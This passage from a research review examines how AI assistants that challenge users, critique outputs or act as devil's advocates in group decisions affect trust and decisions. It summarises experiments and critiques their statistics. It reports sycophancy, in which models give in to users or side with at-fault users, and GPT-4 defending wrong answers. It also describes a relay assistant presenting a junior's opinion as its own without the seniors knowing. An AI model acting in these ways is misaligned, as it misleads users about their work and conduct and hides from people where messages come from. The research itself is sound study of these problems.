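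Newer assistants often fail in the opposite way, by giving in when a user argues with them. The difference may depend more on what the user says than on the age of the model, since Du and colleagues observed that sycophancy mostly appears after a user reveals an opinion. A consultant who asks "Are you sure about these margins?" expresses doubt but offers no alternative view for the model to adopt. If she wrote "I think the menswear brand is better", the model might agree with her. No one seems to have tested both kinds of challenge on the same professionals.

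Defending an answer and correcting a user are both forms of pushback, but a model defends an answer only after a user challenges it. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and consultants challenge 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. They will challenge 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. A model that defends every challenged answer will therefore defend a mistake in 60% of these exchanges, although only 20% of its answers are wrong. This share rises as consultants get better at noticing errors.

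Suppose an assistant corrects what the analyst's memo says about the forty shops. If the assistant is good at finding errors, most of its corrections will be justified, and losing trust in it because of them would usually be a mistake. The analyst can also start the disagreement, by catching a false figure in the assistant's table. If it replies with three paragraphs about its careful methods, losing trust in it would be sensible. An experiment that grouped both cases together as "AI disagreement" could find that trust fell by half a point without showing whether it should have fallen.

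Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking a model's answers outside the chat and having separate AI "judges" criticise them. A separate judge hasn't given an earlier answer in the conversation that could bias its criticism. But if the judge runs on the same model, its agreement may be no more independent than that of the agents in Adavi and colleagues' study.

### Automated feedback on workers

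Some studies that seem to be about AI criticism at work are about software that evaluates employees. The most misleading here is a Carnegie Mellon University experiment by Brown, Woolley and colleagues. Miller announced it in *New Research Explores How AI Can Build Trust in Knowledge Work*, reporting that real-time AI feedback raised both performance and trust.

The 140 participants did simulated home-care tasks online, under high or low uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive automated feedback during the task and others none. Everyone then got an algorithmic rating based on their performance. Those who had received feedback found the rating more trustworthy, particularly when the task was uncertain.

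Despite the headline, the participants were not caregivers, and their task was caring for a simulated patient, not the analysis or writing that most people mean by knowledge work. Some of the feedback on their performance may have been positive, and the study did not compare criticism with praise. Participants rated their trust in a performance score, not in an assistant whose advice they could accept or reject.

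Brown and colleagues propose that feedback gave people a better idea of how well they were working, so the final rating surprised them less. This explanation may still be relevant to pushback. An analyst may take the news about the forty shops better while drafting the memo than after finishing it. But the experiment tested how surprise affects trust in a score, and an early objection from an assistant could simply be annoying.

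*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment closer to real work, in which a company's employees received AI feedback on their performance. The researchers report strong evidence of both a deployment effect, in which better feedback raises productivity, and a disclosure effect, in which employees become less productive when they learn that the feedback came from AI. An AI system's criticism could therefore be both useful and unwelcome, though productivity can fall for reasons other than lost trust.

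Professionals' responses also depend on who sees the AI system's recommendations. Lu and colleagues ran a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm, in work that *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes as still in draft. When only managers saw the recommendations, buyers put in more effort, which the researchers attribute to competition and monitoring. When buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they put in less effort and relied on the AI too much, and costs rose. The extra effort seems to benefit the firm, but it is weak evidence about trust, since people may work harder because they fear what their boss will learn from the system.

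### How much evidence comes from professionals

The studies of professionals concern real expertise but differ from the situation of an analyst whose assistant objects to her forecast.

| Study | People | Design | What happened between them and the system | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Loan evaluators | Field experiment | Evaluators accepted or rejected recommendations | Quality of loan decisions |
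| *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* | Company employees | Field experiment | AI evaluated employees' performance | Productivity |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | Randomised task | AI supplied predictions | Diagnostic performance |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers | Log analysis | Officers decided after seeing recommendations | Loan profits |
| Walsh | Management consultants | Log analysis | GPT-4 defended answers that consultants questioned | Rhetorical tactics |
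| Adavi and colleagues | Technology workers | Interviews | GPT-4 agents built on people's ideas | Stated trust and preferences |

None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to an assistant that either did or didn't object to their views and then compared how much the two groups trusted it. The special issue of *Management Science* contains eight field experiments, two of them on customers. According to the editors' descriptions, the other six varied such things as access to AI suggestions, the way salespeople worked with AI, and whether truck drivers knew they were talking to a chatbot, but none varied whether the system challenged the worker.

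Existing randomised experiments with professionals address other questions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 CVs to test his argument that people pay less attention as AI improves. He calls this a field experiment, although he hired the recruiters for the study. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors comes closest to testing the effect of pushback, but their assistant only stated a diagnosis, and they did not vary whether it challenged the doctor.

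The admissions experiment suggests one way to run such a trial without harming anyone. It covered 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle and relied on predictive multiplicity, the fact that models that are equally accurate overall can give different predictions for the same person. A lender could likewise assign each application at random to one of two equally accurate models. Where the models differed, chance would determine whether the recommendation matched the evaluator's first decision, and the lender would not knowingly give any applicant a worse model. The lender would then only need to ask evaluators how much they trusted the recommendation.

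This would test contradiction alone, without an explanation or criticism of anyone's work. To test criticism, a firm could randomly give half its analysts an assistant instructed to challenge their drafts. If professionals' trust ratings have a standard deviation of one point, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop like the one in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions. With 20 in each group, the number of doctors per condition in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, the drop would have to be nearly twice as large for the same chance of detection.

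## Critiques and pauses built into work tools

Some of the technology workers whom Adavi and colleagues interviewed wanted an AI tool that would tell them when an idea was bad. Software companies can build something like this into the interface instead of relying on what the assistant says in conversation. One option is a provocation, which is a short critique or alternative shown beside an AI suggestion to make the user think again. Another is a cognitive forcing function, which makes users think before they can accept an AI output, for example by asking them a question first.

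Suppose the 8% forecast had come from the analyst's spreadsheet software instead of from her. A provocation under the figure could note that it comes from a year with forty openings, and she could read this or ignore it. A forcing function might instead disable the button that inserts the forecast into her memo until she typed what the 8% assumes. This would make her stop and think without telling her that anything was wrong.

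### Less over-reliance, lower ratings

Medicine and aviation used forcing functions before AI assistants did, such as checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing functions with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, and later research on forcing functions builds on their experiment. They recruited about 200 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

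The forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. In their review of this research, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) suggest that explanations can fail because people may treat having one as a sign that the system is competent, and not check whether the explanation makes sense.

But Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The designs that most reduced over-reliance were often frustrating or cumbersome to use. Lower trust could be a sign of annoyance or a sensible response to noticing the AI's mistakes. A developer who looked only at the ratings would remove the feature in either case.

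Forcing functions helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. Such functions may therefore help least with the users who are most inclined to accept whatever the software suggests.

Later studies looked for gentler designs. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of the AI's explanation, so they had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Both tasks have answers that people can check, unlike much of the writing that office workers ask an assistant to do.

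### One shortlist, step by step

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) worry that people who use AI for office work will accept any output without obvious errors and stop judging whether it suits the purpose. They consider this a greater danger than factual errors, because developers know how to reduce those. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant. The team built a prototype for shortlisting, which means choosing a few items from a long list, in a spreadsheet. A language model proposes criteria, ranks the rows by them and writes a short critique of each criterion.

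In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) explain the prototype through an imaginary user, Clara, who helps her local government choose which charities receive grants. She loads the applications and types "Prioritise children". The software suggests three criteria: whom the charity serves, how much money it requests and how specific its proposal is.

The first criterion looks for words relating to children. The provocation beside it suggests adding others, such as "school", and Clara does so. The next provocation points out that a larger grant might not achieve more, so she reduces the importance of the amount to "low". The third warns that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success. This makes her think of the charity's past performance, a criterion the software hadn't offered. Her spreadsheet has no data on that, so she decides to ask the shortlisted charities.

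A small change like the second one can reorder the list. Each row scores 1 point for meeting a criterion of high importance, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low. Suppose the criteria for children and amount are set to high, and specificity to medium. A holiday camp that meets the criteria for children and amount scores 2, and a reading scheme that meets those for children and specificity scores 1.66. After Clara sets the amount to low, the camp's score drops to 1.33 and it falls below the reading scheme.

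### What happened with 24 spreadsheet users

Drosos and colleagues tested the prototype with 24 people from a list of spreadsheet users who had volunteered for research. Nearly all were experienced with spreadsheets, and 15 regularly used AI tools. The researchers split them into two groups of 12 with similar experience and showed provocations to only one group. Half of each group shortlisted charity grants, and the other half picked films for a "family movie night of bad movies". Participants thought aloud as they worked and received $50 for a 90-minute session.

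The best evidence of critical thinking comes from what participants said. One realised that they had been assuming bigger grants do proportionally more good. Another called a critique of box-office takings "not useful", but only after working out what would be worth investigating instead. The researchers classified such remarks using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from recalling ideas to judging them, and found examples at every level they looked for. They also heard people question their own knowledge and assumptions about how the AI worked.

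The researchers reported only kinds of remarks that the group without provocations never made. But a provocation gives people something to talk about, so talking more does not necessarily mean they thought more. The researchers acknowledge that they wanted provocations to succeed, and say they discarded many of their early themes after looking for other interpretations.

The measurements showed much less. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists, but the difference could have been due to chance. They changed the software's settings about as often as people who saw none, and scored slightly lower on questionnaires about how much they had reflected. Their median trust score was 5.29, compared with 5.04 without provocations, but this difference was not significant either.

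With groups of 12, the study had a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The difference in trust was about 0.5 standard deviations, which would take roughly 65 people per group to detect reliably. An approximate 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.3 standard deviations to a rise of 1.3, so provocations could have lowered trust slightly or raised it a lot. Twenty-four people are enough to suggest why some provocations fail and to show that a provocation can make someone reconsider an assumption, but too few to show how often this happens or whether it improves the average shortlist.

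From the interviews, Drosos and colleagues identify five factors that affect whether people would welcome a provocation: the urgency of the task, its importance, the user's expertise, whether she can act on the provocation, and how responsible she feels for the result.

One participant said provocations might put people off during a "quick and dirty job" but would be very useful in a large project. Participants expected to pay more attention when giving away thousands of pounds than when choosing a film. Someone who knew little about charities was glad to learn that a new charity might have no track record. But people who knew a subject well could find that a provocation repeated what they already thought.

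Opinions differed on whether a provocation should tell the user what to do. Clara can add the word "school" in seconds, but she has to work out for herself how to handle detailed proposals that fail. One participant was likely to ignore any warning that didn't lead to an action, and others compared provocations to cookie notices. But some critiques that confused people also made them rethink a criterion.

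It is harder to design tools that keep users responsible for their decisions. One participant liked provocations that said "may", because this left the decision to the user. Another said that provocations let them think less about how to organise the data, although a suggestion to add a column led them to think about it more. Users who expect the software to notice what is missing may stop looking for it themselves.

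### Questioning the plan before accepting the draft

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on longer outputs and with a larger sample. They studied execution plans, the lists of steps that some AI systems propose before carrying out a request. They recruited 214 people through Prolific, 71% in the UK and the rest in the United States. They describe the participants as professional and semi-professional knowledge workers, but the sample included people from many industries and some who were unemployed. Sessions lasted about an hour and paid £12.50 per hour.

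Participants reviewed plans and drafts that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft. One task was to report on user reviews of a note-taking app. The plan included a step to emphasise the positives, so the draft praised the app and played down many complaints that notes did not sync and reminders disappeared. In another task, the summary of a council meeting left out the follow-up actions that the task required.

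After rating how ready the plan and draft were, each participant used one of four versions of the software:

- The assumptions version made people choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, by selecting from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if version made them name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A combined version asked the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.
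- The control version had only a "Proceed" button.

Participants then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if the participant identified the planted mistake or, when there was none, didn't report one.

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions version and highest with the what-if version, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither version differed detectably from the "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but this analysis shows only that they did better than the what-if questions, not that asking any of the questions was better than asking none.

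The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It reports that the assumptions version comes last in a statistical model of accuracy that adjusts for the task and for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI.

| Version | People | Rank on unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as reported | Adjusted accuracy, if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% | 67% |
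| Combined | 59 | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| "Proceed" button | 60 | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The last column shows what the figures would be if the model had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. This seems likely, because the reported figures rank the versions in the opposite order from the unadjusted results. The model also estimates that people were more accurate on tasks with planted mistakes, while the unadjusted results show they were less accurate. If the scoring was reversed, the appendix would support the assumptions questions over the "Proceed" button. But the paper gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, and the correction for multiple comparisons in the second would not normally explain such a large gap. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to settle this.

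Dropout may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the versions in rotation, so the groups should have started out about equal, and they attribute the differences in final size to people dropping out. If so, the assumptions version lost at least a quarter of its users, and those who stayed may have caught more mistakes because they were more patient. Tiresome questions can't fully explain the dropout, however, since 59 people finished the combined version, which asked the most.

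The extra questions did not seem to make the work more burdensome. Overall workload (mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people felt they had done) did not differ detectably between versions, and neither did participants' ratings of how much they had thought critically. Participants rated the combined version as the most helpful even though it did not detectably reduce over-reliance, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings.

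In a separate study, 12 people tried the assumptions, what-if and "Proceed" versions in interviews. Six liked the assumptions questions best, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. After the assumptions question, they went back to a step in the plan and saw that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source material. Another said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

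Ghosh and colleagues measured people's trust in AI tools only before the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether any version lowered trust. Of the three sets of questions, the assumptions version helped people catch mistakes best, but we don't know whether it avoids the loss of trust that Buçinca and colleagues found.

### Questions that experts find condescending

A question can be useful to one person and tiresome to another, depending on what each already knows. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares observations of two tools that ask questions specific to a field. ArtBot, based on Meta's Llama 3, discussed works of art with 13 participants. It might ask whether knowing that an artist made a work during a revolution would change someone's interpretation of it. Privy, based on GPT-4.1, helped 12 people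 who develop AI systems find privacy risks in a design. It presented possible safeguards as questions, such as how a feature could encourage users to review their sharing settings.

Both tools gave further help only after people contributed their own ideas. Some participants found the tools' questions engaging and said the questions raised points they had not considered. People who knew less about the subject were more likely to describe the tools as informative. However, novices sometimes took the tools for experts and may have given their suggestions too much weight.

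The questions annoyed some ArtBot users, who wanted an authoritative interpretation of the art, and some Privy users, who expected a finished privacy review from a short description of their system. Experts sometimes found questions condescending or redundant, especially when a tool challenged an assumption they had already thought through. The analyst might react the same way if she had spent all week on the number of shops and her software asked whether she had considered it.

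von Davier and colleagues argue that questions based on knowledge of a field work better than general ones such as "Why?". They acknowledge that this is speculation, since neither tool had a version that asked general questions. Their observations give a better idea of who gets annoyed than of which questions to ask. A tool could take the user's expertise into account, but it would first have to estimate that expertise correctly.

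### Is a pause a form of disagreement?

One could object that most of these features do not disagree with the user. Clara did not write the criteria, so a critique of them is not a critique of her judgement. But when an assistant tells the analyst that her own forecast is wrong, it criticises weeks of her work. If people lose trust because disagreement hurts their pride, software that critiques its own output should reduce trust less than an assistant that challenges the user.

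The data don't establish this. Drosos and colleagues detected no drop in trust among their participants, which fits the idea, but their study was too small to rule out a modest drop. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that pride can't be the only cause, because people gave less favourable ratings to features that made them think about the AI's advice but didn't criticise their work. The delay or the effort may have been enough to irritate them.

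ArtBot comes closer to challenging the user because it asks people to reconsider their interpretations. Experts' complaints suggest that people mind having their own assumptions questioned. But von Davier and colleagues did not compare this with questions about the AI's assumptions, and they report no trust ratings.

Comparing separate studies can't distinguish the effect of whose work is criticized from the effect of how much effort the criticism demands. People could ignore the provocations in the shortlisting software, whereas a forcing function makes them stop. An experiment could show analysts the same sentence about the forty shops, attached to either their own forecast or the software's, and require half of each group to respond before continuing. Trust should fall more for analysts' own forecasts if hurt pride is the cause, and more when they have to respond, regardless of whose forecast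 it is, if the cause is the interruption.

Software that criticises itself could also gain more trust than it deserves. In Drosos and colleagues' study, people who saw provocations agreed more strongly that the system "provides security" (a median rating of 5, compared with 3 for those who didn't). They were also less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestions could be wrong, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.039) and came from one of 14 questions, so it may well be a fluke. But people might reasonably assume that software which points out some weaknesses has checked for the rest. If it warned the analyst about inflation but missed the forty shops, she might feel safer sending the board a forecast that was still wrong.

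## AI dissent in group decisions

Suppose the analyst presents her 8% forecast to a sales director, a finance director and a junior colleague, and an assistant in the group chat points out the forty shops. Unlike a private objection, this one is visible to everyone, so it may prompt the junior colleague to mention that two shops are about to close, which nobody else in the meeting knows. If he already doubted the forecast but didn't want to contradict two directors, he is no longer the only one objecting. But if the sales director has told the chief executive to expect 8%, he now looks careless in front of people who work for him, like the adviser in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The sales director and the junior colleague could end up trusting the assistant to very different degrees.

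### Assigned and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the view a group favours to make the group examine it, whether or not the advocate believes the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues contrasted this assigned dissent with authentic dissent, which comes from someone who really disagrees. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) summarise this research in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. They write that dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it, and that people playing a role find sincere dissent hard to imitate.

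As in the worked example with Bayes' rule, an objection gives the group little information if it comes from someone whose job is to object to everything. People in this role may also worry that the group will reject them for objecting.

A language model has no position in the group to lose, which solves the second problem. Chiang and colleagues hoped it would also help with the first by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints", but a model instructed to oppose the group is also playing an assigned role.

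### Arguing with the majority or with another AI

Chiang and colleagues recruited 350 people through Prolific and put them into groups of three, some of which later lost a member. The 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and voted.

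The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss the cases with no devil's advocate or with one of four, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two opposed whatever most of the group had initially predicted, and the other two opposed RiskComp. In each pair, one posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, while the other replied whenever someone defended the prediction it opposed.

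Only the advocate that opposed RiskComp and replied to people produced a statistically significant improvement in the groups' decisions. The researchers interpret this as more appropriate reliance on RiskComp. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about half a case out of eight. Because four advocates were each compared with groups that had none, one result this close to the significance threshold could be due to chance. The version that did not reply may have helped groups accept more of RiskComp's correct predictions, but the effect narrowly missed significance.

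Neither advocate that opposed the majority had a significant effect. These conditions had only 23 and 17 groups, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. RiskComp was also right on only about 56% of the cases the researchers drew the tasks from, which gave the advocates that opposed it an advantage.

Groups with the most successful advocate made the most accurate decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. Constant objections may have made members doubt themselves and each other. However, people rated the two advocates that replied as better and more collaborative than those that did not. Chiang and colleagues measured reliance through the groups' decisions and asked about satisfaction with the advocate, but did not use a trust scale.

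### Three seniors and a junior

Chiang and colleagues' participants had equal status, so nobody risked much by disagreeing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added a hierarchy. They recruited 48 Koreans with an average age of 26 and about two years of work experience, and divided them into 12 groups of four. In each group, they randomly assigned three people to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior".

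The seniors could decide whether the junior received an extra 5,000 won (a few dollars) on top of a promised 15,000, though everyone actually received 20,000. Each group spent 20 minutes choosing whom to promote to team leader and another 20 choosing a contractor. Seniors were instructed to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually wanted something different from the other three.

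Each group did one task without AI and the other with an assistant based on GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the assistant summarised the leading view and questioned it. It had instructions to first agree with something people had said and then gently raise an alternative. Because the seniors usually formed the majority, these challenges also tended to help the junior.

Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied when the assistant took part. On seven-point scales, juniors' average satisfaction with the discussion and teamwork rose from 3.92 to 4.68, and seniors' rose from 5.50 to 5.84. Satisfaction with the decision rose too. Juniors also felt slightly safer expressing their opinions (4.08 compared with 3.67), but with only 12 juniors, this difference could easily be due to chance. One junior said the assistant had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. A senior found the assistant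 useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

The seniors' ratings offer some reassurance that they were not badly embarrassed when a machine questioned their preferred option for 20 minutes. But they were anonymous, had no reputation in the group and would probably never meet the others again, so a real sales director would have more to lose.

The experiment also didn't compare the assistant with one that agreed with the seniors or one that only kept the conversation going. Participants could tell which task included the AI, and some may have liked the novelty.

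### Passing on a junior's objection

An assistant that raises its own objections might miss the one a junior member wants to make. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that takes a private message from the junior member, rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. An anonymous message would still reveal that someone disagreed, and in a group with only one junior member, the senior members could probably guess who.

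In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report on an experiment with 96 Koreans recruited online, in 24 groups of three seniors and one junior. Each group did one task without AI and one with an AI assistant. In 12 groups, the assistant produced only its own counterarguments. In the other 12, it could also relay the junior's messages. Only the junior knew about the relay, and the seniors couldn't tell whose ideas they were reading because the assistant also kept making its own counterarguments.

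The averages for the first 12 groups match those in the 2025 paper, so they are apparently the same groups and not a replication. The 2026 paper combines the two sets of groups when it reports how people felt without AI. Subtracting the 2025 figures from these combined averages shows how the relay juniors rated their own task without AI:

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | Counterargument groups, without AI | With AI | Relay groups, without AI | With AI |
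|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable expressing opinions | 3.67 | 4.08 | 4.83 | 3.17 |
| Satisfied with discussion and teamwork | 3.92 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 3.45 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 3.79 | 3.38 |

Juniors felt much less safe with the relay, which was meant to make them feel safer. Using regressions that accounted for each person rating both tasks, Lee and colleagues estimate that juniors' sense of safety fell by 1.40 points with the relay and did not change with counterarguments alone. Juniors also felt about one point more marginalised with the relay, but half a point less marginalised with counterarguments alone. Seniors' ratings barely changed with either version.

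Juniors did not send more messages with either version. With the relay, they typed about 130 more characters than without AI, roughly a quarter more, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If the count includes the private messages, the extra text may be what juniors wrote to the assistant. Juniors with only counterarguments wrote about as much as they did without AI, though they were more satisfied with the discussion.

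### Why the relay backfired

In interviews, many juniors said they expected the group to take their opinion more seriously if it came from the AI. But the seniors discounted what the AI said. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said, and another explained that its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person.

Seniors could ignore the assistant in either version, but this hurt juniors more when the assistant was relaying their point. Suppose the analyst's junior colleague privately tells the assistant about the two closing shops, and the directors scroll past the assistant's message. He learns that they don't care about his point, and he can't defend it without revealing that it came from him. If the assistant had generated the point itself, he would have lost nothing and could have joined in to support it.

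Nemeth's distinction fits this explanation. Relaying a junior's objection through the AI made it look as if it came from a machine whose job was to object, rather than from somebody who believed it. That protected the junior's identity but removed what makes genuine dissent persuasive. The fit is imperfect, though. The juniors preferred the bold option largely because their instructions encouraged it, so their dissent wasn't entirely genuine either.

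The regressions are consistent with juniors feeling ignored. With the relay, their sense of having influenced the outcome fell by 1.24 points and their sense of support from teammates fell by 1.04, while counterarguments alone had no detectable effect on either. But the regressions can't show that feeling ignored caused the loss of safety, since something else about the relay could have caused both.

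The extra work is one possible explanation. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the assistant and wait for its next turn, when the conversation might have moved on. They reported more time pressure and mental demand than without AI. One also complained that the assistant had phrased an idea too formally. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people edit the wording and choose when the assistant posts it. That would help with these problems, but not with seniors who ignore a message because it comes from a machine.

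The size of the harm is uncertain. Juniors in the relay groups felt unusually safe without AI, at 4.83 compared with 3.67 in the other groups, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. If the researchers ran the relay groups after the 2025 experiment, they also didn't randomly assign groups to versions. The regression uses a single estimate of noise for all participants, although juniors' ratings varied far more than seniors', so it probably overstates the precision of the results for 12 juniors.

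In a direct comparison of the two uses of AI, juniors rated their overall satisfaction with the decision process at 4.92 with counterarguments and 2.92 with the relay, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated safety higher with counterarguments, at 4.08 compared with 3.17, but that gap could be due to chance.

The juniors' discomfort also didn't give them much influence. Across the 24 groups, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The tasks had no correct answer, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly.

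### One question about trust

In these experiments, most questions about the assistant covered satisfaction and cooperation, but one covered whether participants trusted it to present opinions fairly. That kind of trust is closer to moral trust than to performance trust.

Seniors who had heard only the assistant's own counterarguments rated its fairness at 4.69 out of 7 and their satisfaction with its help at 3.72. They apparently found it more fair than useful, even though it kept questioning the option they preferred. Juniors in the same groups rated its fairness at 5.58. This higher rating fits the idea that people trust a system more when it takes their side, but the difference was not significant.

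With the relay, juniors rated fairness 4.00, significantly lower than with counterarguments alone. They knew that the assistant was presenting a junior's opinion as its own, and may have thought this unfair or felt that the assistant represented them badly. The seniors, who didn't know, rated fairness 4.78, almost the same as in the other groups. A company that introduced a relay would probably have to tell its staff, and these ratings don't show how seniors would react to learning that some of the AI's objections came from a junior.

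### Finding the best candidate

Lee and colleagues could measure how people felt about a decision but not whether it was right. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a hidden profile, a task with a best option that a group can find only by combining facts held by different members. They recruited 414 people through Prolific rather than from a shared workplace and put them into 138 groups of three to choose a candidate for a university post.

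Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each person saw two more that the others didn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings:

| Exceptional ratings | Seen by everyone | Only by member 1 | Only by member 2 | Only by member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Candidate C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

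Before the discussion, member 1 saw three exceptional ratings for A, member 2 saw three for B, and member 3 saw three for C, so each had a good reason to favour a different candidate. They had to share what they knew to discover that A was best, and each earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for A.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to discuss the candidates without an assistant, with a shared assistant that wrote to everyone, or with a separate assistant for each member that wrote privately. After each message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage someone quiet, or play devil's advocate. If the highest-scoring option scored above 70 out of 100, the assistant did it. As devil's advocate, it named the group's favourite and made a case for a rival in fewer than 75 words.

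The assistant didn't know the candidates' ratings unless someone mentioned them, so it would argue against candidate A as readily as against B. The researchers had told it which subjects, such as teaching or funding, each member held private ratings on, but an assistant in a real meeting often wouldn't know whom to ask.

Without an assistant, 15 of 46 groups (33%) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with either kind of assistant. This is good evidence that the assistant as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Nearly everyone received a summary, while 56% of people with a private assistant and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. Groups that agreed quickly were more likely to trigger one, so comparing groups that did and didn't see it wouldn't isolate its effect either.

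The assistants may have helped partly by getting people to agree. Members of groups with an assistant sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, even though the assistant was designed partly to prevent hasty agreement, and they were more likely to vote unanimously. Because a split vote counted as a failure, more agreement alone could raise the success rate. Among groups in which no member had enough information after the discussion to see that A was best, six of 11 with an assistant still chose A, compared with one of eight without. These samples are very small, but better use of the evidence can't easily explain the difference.

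Groups with the shared assistant may also have disclosed more information. They revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for A, compared with 1.7 for groups without an assistant. Groups with private assistants showed no clear increase, even though they chose A just as often.

### Public and private challenges

Córdova and colleagues asked people who had an assistant to rate it on eight questions, including whether it felt like a collaborator and whether they would use it again. None was about trust. People rated the shared assistant higher than the private ones on all eight, and the difference was significant on seven. It narrowly missed significance on the question most relevant to dissent, which was whether the assistant had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments.

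Some people with private assistants disliked that group members were receiving different messages. They may have doubted the AI's motives, since none of them could see what it was telling the others. A shared assistant gives everyone the same messages, so the group can at least judge its behaviour together.

People in groups with either assistant rated their discussion no better or worse than people in groups without one. People rated teamwork lower in groups with Chiang and colleagues' most successful advocate, but that advocate replied every time someone defended RiskComp's prediction. Córdova and colleagues' assistants objected only when GPT-5 judged that an objection would help, and they also offered summaries and encouragement. Either difference could explain why people minded these assistants less, though the studies also used different tasks and models.

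The participants who preferred a shared assistant were strangers who chatted for about eight minutes and had no reputation to protect. The sales director might prefer a private message about the forty shops before the meeting, while his junior colleague might prefer that everyone see it.

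## Pushback on personal problems

Suppose the analyst skipped her brother's birthday dinner to finish the memo, called him childish when he complained, and now asks her AI assistant whether she was wrong. She can't check its answer against a spreadsheet or next year's results. If the assistant says she was wrong, it is criticising how she treats her family, which may hurt more than criticism of the memo. She also has some reason to doubt its opinion, because it has heard only her side.

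The experiments on advice about personal problems recruited American adults in general, not knowledge workers. They differ most in what they compared pushback with, and that choice strongly affects what they can prove.

### Approval compared with disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, published in *Science*) reports the largest effects. It studies what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

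To see how common this is, the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

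Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or shared the forum's disapproval, and wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second (801 people) varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI system had written the reply.

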